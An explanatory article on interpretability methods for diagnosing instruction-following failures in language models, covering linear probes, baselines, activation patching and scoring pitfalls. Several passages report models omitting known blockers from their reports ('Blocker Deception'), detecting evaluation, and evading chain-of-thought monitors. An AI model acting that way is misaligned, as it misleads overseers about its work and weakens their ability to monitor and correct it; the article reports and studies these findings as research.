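# Why language models fail to follow instructions: evidence from probes, activation analysis and targeted tests

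## What counts as failing an instruction, and what can be measured inside a model?

Instruction following is the ability of a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text one fragment at a time, to produce output that meets the requirements in its prompt. Models first learn to predict the next fragment of text across very large datasets. Developers then train them on specially formatted examples of instructions and on human ratings of their responses (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The trained models handle most everyday requests but still fail on some that have little ambiguity.

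Suppose a user asks for a one-page résumé that contains the words "Python", "Kubernetes" and "Terraform". The model returns a fluent, well-organised page that includes only "Python", though it might well list all three keywords if the user asked for them a moment later. *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, a paper from the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, starts from the observation that models often fail to follow even simple and clear instructions. The output rarely shows why, so researchers have begun to look for the cause in the numbers a model computes while producing its answer.

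### Omitted words, forbidden words and answers that should not exist

Instruction adherence means that an output does what the instruction required, judged by a stated criterion. The choice of criterion can change the result. If the instruction is to mention Kubernetes, a résumé that uses the common abbreviation "K8s" would satisfy most recruiters but fail a check for the exact word.

Research on the inner causes of failure has concentrated on three cases:

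- **Omission:** content that the instruction required is absent from the output, as with the missing keywords.
- **Forbidden content:** the output contains something the instruction ruled out. The user says not to use the word "passionate", and the résumé opens with "Passionate engineer".
- **Missed abstention:** the model gives a substantive answer where it should have declined. To abstain is to decline such an answer, for example by saying that the information is insufficient.

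A forbidden word is easier to locate than an omission. It appears at one exact place in the text, so a researcher can examine what the model computed immediately before it. If a résumé leaves out a required word such as "Terraform", the word could have gone into the skills list, the summary or any of several job descriptions, and the failure is only certain once the text has ended.

A model that fails to abstain has failed an instruction only if it was told to abstain. In some experiments the prompt includes a rule, such as "reply 'insufficient information' if the passage does not contain the answer", and a model that answers anyway has broken it. In many others the prompt contains only an unanswerable question, perhaps about a person who never existed, and the researchers judge that the model should decline. Confidently inventing an answer may then be a serious error, but it breaks no instruction.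 Many studies test only this second situation. They can show whether a model distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions, which it must also do to obey a conditional rule about abstaining, but not whether it would apply the rule.

Instructions can also leave the right response unclear. If a user asks for the keyword "Terraform" but their work history never mentions it, a model that adds it follows the instruction but may be dishonest, and a model that asks about it may be doing the most useful thing. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better than its earlier models at such judgements, filling routine gaps from context and asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. A checker that searches for three keywords would mark such a question as a failure. For this reason, the cleanest experiments use requirements that nobody could reasonably want the model to question.

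### How researchers score adherence

The simplest way to check whether a model followed an instruction is to run a short program on its response. IFEval, a benchmark that Google researchers released in 2023, popularised this approach. It has about 500 prompts and 25 types of instruction that code can verify, such as using given keywords, avoiding given words, staying above or below a word count, and writing without commas. Its two main figures are instruction-level accuracy, the share of individual instructions that the model satisfied, and prompt-level accuracy, the share of prompts in which it satisfied every instruction.

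The gap between those figures can be large. If a model follows each instruction 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it will follow every instruction in about 86% of three-instruction prompts (0.95³) and about 60% of ten-instruction prompts. Real failures are probably not independent, but the arithmetic shows how a model can score well on single instructions and still disappoint users who give long lists. The résumé's score also depends on how instructions are counted, since it gets one out of three if the keywords count as three instructions and zero if they count as one.

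Programs are cheap to run and consistent, but they match text literally. A search for "Java" also matches "JavaScript", and a search for "I don't know" misses "the passage doesn't say". Programs also can't easily check whether a response has a warm tone or whether an explanation suits a child. For these requirements, researchers give the instruction and the response to another language model, called the judge, and ask it for a verdict. A judge can recognize paraphrases, which makes it especially useful for detecting abstention. It also makes mistakes, so its verdicts are reliable evidence only to the extent that researchers have compared them with human verdicts on the same kind of material.

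A fair test of abstention mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones and also counts needless refusals as errors, because a model that declined every question would get a perfect score on a set of only unanswerable questions.

All these choices also affect research on model internals. When researchers look for an internal signal that separates successes from failures, they rely on the scorer to label each run. If it wrongly marks every response containing "K8s" as a failure, the signal they find may partly reflect the use of abbreviations.

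Omissions persist in the newest models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026 and found that both performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's account of the models' testing and risks, discusses this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception".

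The finding is relevant here because the model probably had access to the information it left out. A failed attempt to open a file normally leaves an error message in the text the model is working from. The system card's highlights, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also describe the obstacles as "known". The omissions may not all have broken an instruction, since a user may expect an honest report without asking for one. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, which suggests that at least some of them occurred because nobody had stated the requirement explicitly.

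Scores of this kind also may not describe ordinary use if a model behaves differently when tested, and better scoring can't fix this. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting that it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, and concludes that developers are losing ground if scores merely stay similar.

### The parts of a transformer

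Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Engineers know every arithmetic step a transformer performs, but they mostly don't know what the intermediate numbers represent. Researchers who study instruction failures are trying to work out a small part of this.

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". A required keyword may also span several tokens, which the model has to produce one after another. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position and one layer is called an activation, or hidden state.

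Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, then brings in a mixture of their information according to those weights. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may at first include features of both sports and animals, and may lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. Feed-forward layers then process the vector at each position separately. In the résumé example, the word "Terraform" in the user's request can affect what the model writes 300 tokens later only through attention.

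Heads and feed-forward layers do not replace the vector they receive. They add to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, a layer does this at every position:

new vector = old vector + outputs of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward layer

The running sum is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, researchers can measure how much a single head contributed, or add their own vector and see what changes.

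After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. If "Docker" has a score of 7 and "Kubernetes" a score of 5, "Docker" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to come next. If some component added 3 to the score of "Kubernetes", that word would instead be about 2.7 times as likely as "Docker". An instruction can therefore raise the score of the required word and still leave another word more likely, because something else raised the other word's score further.

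The model selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the end of the prompt is the first position that can reflect all of it. Researchers pay special attention to the decision position, the last token position before the model begins its answer or action. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, as many recent models do, the decision position comes after the reasoning.

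A model's reasoning text is unreliable evidence of why it failed an instruction, even though anyone can read it. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, according to the system card results that Mowshowitz lists.

### Three candidate explanations

The two missing keywords could have gone astray in any of three ways.

1. **Missing representation.** The model's activations do not carry the requirement when it matters. Perhaps no attention head brought "Terraform" forward from the prompt while the model was writing the skills list.
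2. **Wrong resolution.** The activations carry the requirement, and the model settles on an outcome that violates it. The demand for a single page, or a work history without Terraform in it, may have prevailed over the keyword.
3. **Unused representation.** The activations carry the requirement and favour the right outcome, but the output does not reflect them. The signal may be too weak, or may sit in a form that later layers do not use.

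Telling these apart takes two kinds of evidence. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), separates the reading of internal representations from their control. The main reading tool in this field is the linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to detect a property from activations while the model stays unchanged. Control includes activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with that from another, and steering, which adds a chosen vector during generation to change behaviour. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results:

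| Explanation | What probes should find in failed runs | What should repair the output |
|---|---|---|
| Missing representation | No sign of the requirement, although the same probe detects it in successful runs | Inserting the missing activation from a successful run, or repeating the requirement in the prompt |
| Wrong resolution | The requirement, along with a signal for the outcome that violates it | Removing or weakening the competing demand |
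| Unused representation | The requirement, along with a signal for the correct outcome | Strengthening that signal, or its effect on later layers |

Information that a probe can read from a model is called decodable, but it may play no part in the model's behaviour, just as an oven thermometer shows the temperature without controlling it. Researchers can test whether it plays a part by altering the representation and observing the output. Bartoszcze and colleagues point out that when this changes the output in a predictable way, the network is using that representation for its decisions and not just passively encoding a correlation.

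Failing to find something is even harder to interpret. Linear probes depend on the assumption that a model encodes concepts as directions in the space of its activations. Bartoszcze and colleagues find much stronger support for the claim that some features are encoded this way than that all are, and they cite a model that encoded the state of a game board in a highly non-linear way. If a linear probe finds no trace of "Terraform", that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't encode that requirement. Interventions are also hard to interpret because, according to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. The features therefore overlap, and an attempt to change one may disturb others.

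Many papers report a representation-behaviour gap, in which information can be decoded from a model's activations but is not reflected in its output. If that information is the requirement itself, the gap is evidence against a missing representation. It does not distinguish wrong resolution from an unused representation, because the requirement is decodable in both cases. Distinguishing them requires a probe for the outcome the model has reached, which is harder to build. Some cases fit both descriptions, such as when a correct signal is narrowly outweighed by a competing one.

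For the same reason, it matters what a probe was trained to detect. *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?* identifies a direction that predicts whether a response will comply. The direction generalizes to unseen tasks but not to unseen types of instruction, and it is more closely related to the phrasing of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task or the instruction. It is useful for predicting success, but finding it does not show whether the model represented a specific requirement, such as "include Terraform".

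Some tests need no access to activations. They change one feature of the prompt about which the explanations disagree. Keller and Eisenmann review an example from research on whether models can track what other people believe. In a standard test, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and forms a false belief about what it contains. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that the character's belief would now be different. Ullman took such errors as evidence that models probably do not represent beliefs. Pi and colleagues later stated explicitly that the character could see inside the bag, and many of the errors disappeared because the prompt now supplied the inference that had been missing.

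A comparable test for the résumé would be to ask the model to list the required keywords before it starts writing. If it lists all three but omits two from the résumé, it evidently had access to the requirement at the start. However, the list also puts the keywords closer to the résumé, which may prevent the omission the test was meant to explain.

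## How is a probe trained, and when can its result be trusted?

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Training a probe is quick once researchers have saved the activations, but working out what high accuracy means is much harder.

### From prompts to a score

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations reveal, before it starts writing, that it will leave "Terraform" out of a résumé. They would take these steps:

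1. Write several hundred résumé requests that all require the word.
2. Let the model answer each request, and label the response 1 if it contains the word and 0 if it does not.
3. Save the activation for each prompt at one layer and one token position, usually the decision position.
4. Fit the probe's weights on part of the data.
5. Score the probe on the rest.

To study a different property, such as whether a question has an answer, researchers would use the same procedure but change the prompts and labels.

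The probe turns an activation h into a probability p:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w · h is the sum of the products. The single number b moves all scores up or down together. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), converts any score z into a value between 0 and 1. Training looks for the w and b that minimise this quantity, given in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026):

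average of −log(probability given to the correct label) + α‖w‖²

The average grows when the probe is confident and wrong. The other term, α times the sum of the squared weights, discourages large weights. Adding it is called regularisation. An activation in a model with 8 billion parameters typically has about 4,000 numbers. With only a few hundred prompts, some set of weights will almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Regularisation limits this problem but does not remove it, so only the score on held-out data counts.

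Researchers also have to choose α and the layer. They should choose both without looking at the test data, because the best test score among 32 layers will be high partly by luck.

The table shows a probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −1 applied to six held-out prompts. For simplicity, each activation has only two numbers.

| Response | Activation h | Score w · h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, includes the word | (2.0, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.92 |
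| B, includes the word | (1.5, 1.0) | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| C, includes the word | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| D, omits the word | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| E, omits the word | (0.5, 1.0) | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| F, omits the word | (0.0, 1.0) | −2.0 | 0.12 |

If the probe predicts success whenever p is above 0.5, it is wrong about C and D, so its accuracy is 4 out of 6, or 67%. The AUROC is the share of success-failure pairs in which the probe gives the success a higher p than the failure. There are nine such pairs. A and B outrank all three failures, and C outranks E and F but not D, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

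If b were 2 instead of −1, every score would rise by 3, every p would exceed 0.5, and the probe would predict success for all six prompts. Accuracy would fall to 50%, but the AUROC would still be 0.89 because the order of the scores would not change. A probe can rank cases well and still classify them no better than chance if the cut-off is in the wrong place.

### When the wording gives the label away

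The model computes its activations from the prompt, so a probe may detect only the prompt's wording. If requests for a one-page résumé fail more often, a probe can score well by detecting "one page". To check for this, researchers train a text-only baseline, a classifier that uses the same labels but takes text as input instead of activations. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses one based on sequences of three to five characters.

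Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested whether a model's activations reveal what a request will require of an AI agent. A request might need outside information, further processing such as arithmetic, or a change to an external system such as a booking. The researchers trained a separate probe for each of these three needs on 1,600 requests, and counted a prediction as correct only if all three probes were right. On 920 test requests, the probes for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were correct 94% of the time. Three classifiers that used only the text of the request scored 83 to 86%, so the wording alone accounts for much of the result.

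Choo and colleagues then assembled 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The request already contains the answer, but the title suggests a need to look up live inventory. The probes' accuracy fell to 60%, and that of the text-only classifiers fell to between 36% and 39%. The activations seem to carry information that simple text features miss, though the misleading wording also made the probes less accurate.

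Comparing a probe with a text-only baseline can show that the model has already computed something that simpler methods don't recover from the text. The comparison can't entirely rule out the text as the source of the probe's result, because a powerful enough classifier can recover any property that is computable from the input, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

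Researchers can also hold the text constant. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) tries to detect lies using a direction in activation space that is meant to track what a model knows. On one full dataset, the direction's AUROC was 0.865, but removing the component related to wording lowered it to 0.349, well below chance. On a subset where the lies and the honest denials had identical text, the AUROC was 0.793 with that component and 0.792 without it. The paper counts only the subset as evidence, but the lies and denials in it answered different questions, which may explain part of the score.

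A probe trained to predict errors may only be detecting that a question is hard. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes for correctness with baselines built from features of the prompt, including the category of question. Using the activations improves on these baselines by about 3 percentage points or less, which is within the variation between test sets. The paper argues that a model need not represent whether its output is correct, because that also depends on the world, whereas refusing is a decision the model itself makes. Instruction adherence falls between the two. Whether "Terraform" appears in a response, for example, depends on the model's own choices, but the model may not have made them when it starts writing.

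### Leaks, wrong labels and random labels

A random split may put one paraphrase of a résumé request in the training data and another in the test data. The probe can then reproduce the label it learned for that request. Group-wise splits prevent this by keeping related examples together. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), for example, uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a detail such as "man" or "woman". It keeps both sentences in a pair, and all sentences from the same template context, on the same side of the split.

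Leaks between training and test data usually inflate a probe's score, but they can also lower it. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset of near-identical pairs with opposite labels. After a random split, the training example nearest to a test example often had the opposite label, and a probe at one layer was right only 24% of the time. When both members of each pair were kept on the same side of the split, the same layer reached 56% and the best layer about 88%.

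Wrong labels can also distort a probe's score. Random mistakes tend to make the probe look worse than it is, while mistakes that depend on the wording, such as a checker's rejection of "K8s", can make it look better.

Inaccurate labels can make a probe appear to detect an internal signal. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models to write the conclusions of logical arguments and first labelled the answers by keyword overlap. Two stronger models then judged the answers independently and agreed in 99 to 100% of cases. Their judgements reduced the share of answers marked as correct from 15.7% to 5.5%. The keyword labels had created an apparent internal signal that persisted even when the researchers tested the probes on new kinds of argument. Tasks with exact labels avoid this problem. When labels require judgement, researchers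 should check them before training the probe.

A probe can also learn a task that the model itself never performed. To test for this, researchers give the training examples random labels and train the probe again. A trustworthy probe does much better with the real labels. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes that predicted whether a model's medical answers were correct had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77. With shuffled labels, AUROC averaged 0.488 across all layers, about chance. The best layer still reached 0.62 in one setting, so picking the best layer after seeing the results can make noise look like a weak signal.

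The shuffled-label test supports only part of the paper's conclusion that its probe detects correctness and not spurious structure in the activations. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including the wording, so a probe that uses only the wording would also fall to chance accuracy. Researchers also need the text-only baseline.

### Testing on data from elsewhere

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes to distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones, using 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. When the training and test prompts came from the same mixture, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998. The researchers then left out one dataset at a time, training on the other 28 and testing on the one left out. Across five probe designs, the average AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, and accuracy fell from over 99% to around 80%. In one dataset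 of harmless conversations about using tools, every design flagged more than 97% of the prompts as malicious.

The likely reason is that 22 of the 29 datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts. A probe can do well on the mixture by learning which dataset a prompt came from, and a random split will not expose this.

A comparable transfer test for instruction following would be to train a probe on instructions that require keywords or limit word count, then test it on instructions that forbid certain words. The compliance direction that generalised to new tasks but not to new types of instruction failed such a test.

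### Does a probe find more than the output already shows?

Researchers often take a successful probe as evidence that a model contains information that its output doesn't reveal. To support that claim, they need to compare what the probe recovers with what the output already shows. Two studies from September and October 2026 made this comparison carefully, and both found much less hidden information than the probes alone would suggest.

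Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, concluded that hidden states mostly do not. They tested 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Three of their benchmarks, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU, mainly test knowledge, while TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. Using 50 labelled questions, they subtracted the average activation for incorrect answers from the average for correct ones, and used the resulting direction to score new answers. This simple method performed as well as a logistic-regression probe.

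The result depended on how the researchers read the model's answer. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes two common methods. In cloze scoring, researchers attach each option to the question separately and compare the probabilities the model assigns, so the options never appear together in one prompt. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the options, and researchers take the most probable letter as the model's answer.

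Armstrong and colleagues tested their direction on 36 combinations of model and benchmark, across three knowledge benchmarks. It lost to the best lettered baseline in all 36, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points, but beat cloze scoring in 34. A comparison with cloze scoring alone would have looked like strong evidence of hidden knowledge. A gap of 8.2 to 12.8 points to the lettered baseline remained when they used 200 labelled questions, so a shortage of labels does not explain the loss. They conclude that on these benchmarks the direction reads out the answer the model has already selected.

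On TruthfulQA, however, the direction was more accurate than the model's output in 11 of 12 models, by as much as 41.3 points. A direction based on the answers alone recovered 0.96 of the accuracy and also worked on separate true and false statements. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from a signal that the answer text is true, which the smaller models contain but do not use when choosing an answer. That is closer to real hidden knowledge, but the advantage vanished for Qwen2.5-14B, one of the larger models, and did not appear on the other three benchmarks.

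Villuri and colleagues also compared probes with predictions made from the visible answer. When models wrote out their conclusions in the ordinary way, a classifier using ten features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness, matched the hidden-state probes under the keyword labels (AUROC 0.870 against 0.856). Under the judges' labels, it beat them by 12 to 13 points for a 4-billion-parameter model. Adding the activations to the ten features did not improve the predictions. This was because the models often failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which a reader could see without access to the activations. Even before the answer began, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness better than every hidden-state probe.

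The researchers therefore designed a task in which the form of the answer provides no clues. The model reads some premises and a proposed conclusion, then answers YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions follow from their premises. The others differ from a valid conclusion by a single edit, such as an added "not" or two swapped nouns. The researchers trained the probes on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested every structure.

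Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, answered YES all 1,200 times, so its answers didn't show which conclusions were valid. Yet a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Part of that score came from the plausibility of the conclusions, because a probe still reached 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises from the prompt. But the model evidently used the premises when a conclusion swapped the roles of two things and kept the same words, because the probe scored 0.915 on those conclusions with the premises and only 0.592 without them.

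The information also reached the logits that the model compares to choose between YES and NO. The margin, which is the YES logit minus the NO logit, had an AUROC of 0.887 without any probe. But the margin was positive for every conclusion, so the model always answered YES. On average, the margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point at which the answer would switch to NO, just as every prompt in the résumé example was above the cut-off when b was 2.

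Villuri and colleagues moved the cut-off using a single number fitted on other logical structures, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, moving the average margin almost exactly to the cut-off and largely preserving the order of the conclusions. The table shows how the results changed with model size.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
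| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a corrected cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8-billion-parameter model wrote worse answers than the 4-billion-parameter one because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO, although the prompt required exactly one of those words. The model failed to follow the format instruction, but its logits show that its judgement of the arguments was sound.

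The 4-billion-parameter model also made an error that changing the cut-off could not fix. When the prompt asked for "B" if the conclusion was supported and "A" otherwise, the model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options, which means that it ranked nearly every pair of supported and unsupported conclusions the wrong way round. The model appears to have judged the arguments correctly but attached its verdicts to the wrong letters.

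The probe still outperformed the margin, by 0.076 for the smallest model and by about 0.01 for the larger two, where the confidence intervals only just exclude zero. On the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model judged wrongly, a probe recovered the correct verdict 63% of the time. The tasks were synthetic and in English, the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers did not alter any activations to test whether they caused the answers. Still, this is a clear example of an unused representation, and it could mostly be found without access to the model's internals.

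### What a claim of hidden knowledge must show

To support a claim of hidden knowledge, researchers must show that a probe outperforms any prediction made without looking inside the model. This includes predictions from the prompt's wording and difficulty, the answer's visible features, and the model's output probabilities. Researchers should read those probabilities in the answer format that suits the model best, and correct the cut-off used to turn them into answers. The probe should also keep its advantage on new kinds of data with reliable labels.

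Probes usually improve only modestly on methods that use the model's output alone. Carmichael (2026) found in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the raw probe signal across 14 models. Output-side methods could not recover the remainder, so some of the internal signal is not redundant. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to output-side information raised the AUROC for detecting errors on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for one model and 0.060 for another. The gains were at most 0.004 on a task about identifiers, where the baseline was already close to perfect.

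*Structured but Silent*, by Choo and colleagues, reports a much larger gap. When asked to write the labels, Llama 3.1 8B classified only 68% of the requests correctly, compared with 94% for the probes. The gaps for the other three models were between 25 and 38 points. However, the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the model's prompt contained only four examples. The comparison also used the labels the model wrote, not the probabilities it assigned to them. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts or training might elicit the same labels. A misplaced cut-off or a poor grasp of the categories could explain much of this representation-behaviour gap.

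### Typos, and the value of reading a little later

Probes can also fail on small changes to the input that the model handles easily. David and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of "Crance". The model treated this as France and answered Paris, but the activation at the end of the message had turned by 44 degrees, while activations for different prompts are about 35 degrees apart on average. Turning a vector of length R by an angle θ moves its tip by 2R sin(θ/2), which here is about three-quarters of R. A linear probe's score can change in proportion to that distance.

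The researchers then made about three small edits to each test prompt, such as hitting a neighbouring key, adding a stray capital or changing the punctuation. With the cut-off set so that the probe wrongly flagged 1% of benign prompts, it caught 97.4% of malicious prompts in clean text but only 85.4% in text with typos. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so reporting that figure alone would have hidden the problem. Typos hurt a small neural network reading the same activation just as much as the linear probe, so the weakness came from where the probe was reading rather than from its simplicity.

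A typo has a large effect on the activation at its own position, but the effect on later tokens falls below 15% of that size within about ten tokens. Later tokens draw on the whole message through attention, so one misspelled word has little influence on them. If a probe reads at the end of the user's message, a typo in the last word is too close for its effect to have faded.

David and colleagues addressed the problem by adding a fixed, neutral suffix of about 30 tokens after the message and training the probe on the model's activations at the end of the suffix. The model then discards the suffix and answers from the original prompt, so the extra text cannot change its response. With the suffix, the probe caught 98.7% of malicious prompts with typos and 99.3% of those without. Training the original probe on misspelled prompts helped less, leaving a loss of 3.7 points. On unfamiliar data,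 the suffix raised accuracy only from 77.5% to 81.5%.

Studies of instruction failures often change the end of the prompt, for example by moving a requirement to the last line. This change alone could shift a probe's score, even if the model represents the requirement equally well in both versions. Applying the probe a few tokens later, after text that is the same in both versions, would make the comparison fairer.

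### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent. A linear probe can miss non-linear encodings, and, as *Excess Separability* points out, the result applies only to the chosen layer and position. On the logic task, Villuri and colleagues' probe for Qwen3-0.6B had an AUROC of at most 0.60 through layer 4 but about 0.95 by layer 16. A researcher who looked only at the early layers would have wrongly concluded that the model could not tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. Non-linear encoding seems to have mattered less in the medical study, where small neural networks beat linear probes by an average of only 0.037 AUROC.

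A probe can also fail because of a software bug. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* reports a probe on Mistral-7B that scored 0.534, close to chance, because the code had inserted the model's start-of-text token twice. The score changed after the researchers fixed the bug, so the original score was not reliable evidence about what the model represents. They declined to interpret the new score because they had not computed a chance range for that model.

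A negative result is more convincing if the same procedure works on a similar but easier case. Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves across a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. The false positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so identifying them required following the moves. On paths of four to six moves, the probe scored 0.58, barely better than the margin at 0.54. On paths of two or three moves, it scored 0.70, against 0.59 for the margin. The probe could evidently find this kind of information when it was present, so the model had probably failed to track the longer paths.

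The probe in the résumé example also needs to be tested on runs where the model does mention Terraform. If it cannot detect the requirement even in those runs, it may be reading from the wrong place in the model.

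## How do researchers test whether an internal signal causes the failure?

A probe cannot show whether the model uses the information it reads, so researchers also change activations and see whether the output changes.

### Why a model may not use information it carries

Later layers respond strongly to some directions in the residual stream and hardly at all to others. A probe may detect a by-product of an earlier computation that no later component uses. The information it detects may also be at a token position that no attention head attends to while the model generates its answer.

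In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) gave four-option questions to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B and trained probes to identify the correct option. In the middle layers, the probes could read the correct option's place in the list from the line break after the last option, before the prompt asked for an answer. Changing the part of the activation that the probe used there barely affected the answer, but the same edit had a strong effect at the opening bracket just before the answer letter. They concluded that the models first select an option by its place in the list and only later convert that choice into a letter.

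### Activation patching

Activation patching compares two runs of the same model. For the résumé example, researchers could follow these steps, adapted from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one detail, such as whether the required keyword is "Terraform" or "Docker".
2. Run the model on the Terraform prompt and save its activations.
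3. Run it on the Docker prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards "Terraform".
5. Repeat for other layers, positions or components.

The prompt that produces the behaviour of interest is called clean, and the other is called corrupted. Researchers often report the effect as a share of the difference between the two runs, which Wong and colleagues call faithfulness:

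recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean score.

The choice of prompts limits what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that deal with the person, but not those that make the answer a country. Likewise, comparing a prompt that requires the keyword Terraform with one that requires Docker can show where the model stores the identity of the keyword, but not where it represents that a keyword is required. To find that, researchers could use a corrupted prompt that mentions Terraform without requiring it.

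Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, called noising, tests whether the activation it replaces is necessary for the behaviour.

Restoring a signal and disrupting it can give different results. Suppose the model writes "Terraform" only if one head carries the keyword and another signals that the list still lacks it. Restoring either head alone doesn't bring the word back, but disrupting either one removes it. If both heads carry the keyword and one is enough, restoring either head brings the word back, but disrupting only one has no effect. Some models also have backup heads that become active when the usual head is disrupted. One study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite found that the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, which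 makes the original head look less important than it is.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that using a different metric or corrupting the prompt in a different way could lead to a different interpretation of the results. Its experiments covered models with up to 6 billion parameters.

### Patching only the direction a probe reads

A whole activation contains much more than the property of interest. To test a probe's direction alone, researchers scale its weight vector w to length 1 and use the formula that Wong and colleagues give:

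h_patched = h_corrupted + (w · h_clean − w · h_corrupted) w

This gives the corrupted activation the same score along w as the clean one and leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. For a probe with several weight vectors, the formula becomes h_corrupted + P(h_clean − h_corrupted), where the matrix P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the space those vectors span.

In this example with invented numbers, the score is the margin, the logit of "Terraform" minus the logit of "Docker". It is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. At the chosen site, the activation is (3, 1) in the clean run and (1, 0) in the corrupted run. Suppose later layers add three times the activation's first number to the margin and subtract the second. The probe's direction is w = (0.6, 0.8), which gives a probe score of 2.6 in the clean run and 0.6 in the corrupted run. The patch adds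 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the corrupted activation, where 2 is the difference between the probe scores.

| What the researchers copy | Activation after the patch | Margin | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | −4 | 0 |
| The whole activation | (3, 1) | 1 | 0.63 |
| The probe's direction | (2.2, 1.6) | −2 | 0.25 |
| The first number only | (3, 0) | 2 | 0.75 |

Copying the whole activation makes the model rank "Terraform" above "Docker", but it does not restore the full margin because some of the keyword's influence travels through other positions. The probe's direction separates the two prompts well, but copying only that direction leaves "Docker" ranked higher because the later layers mostly respond to a different direction.

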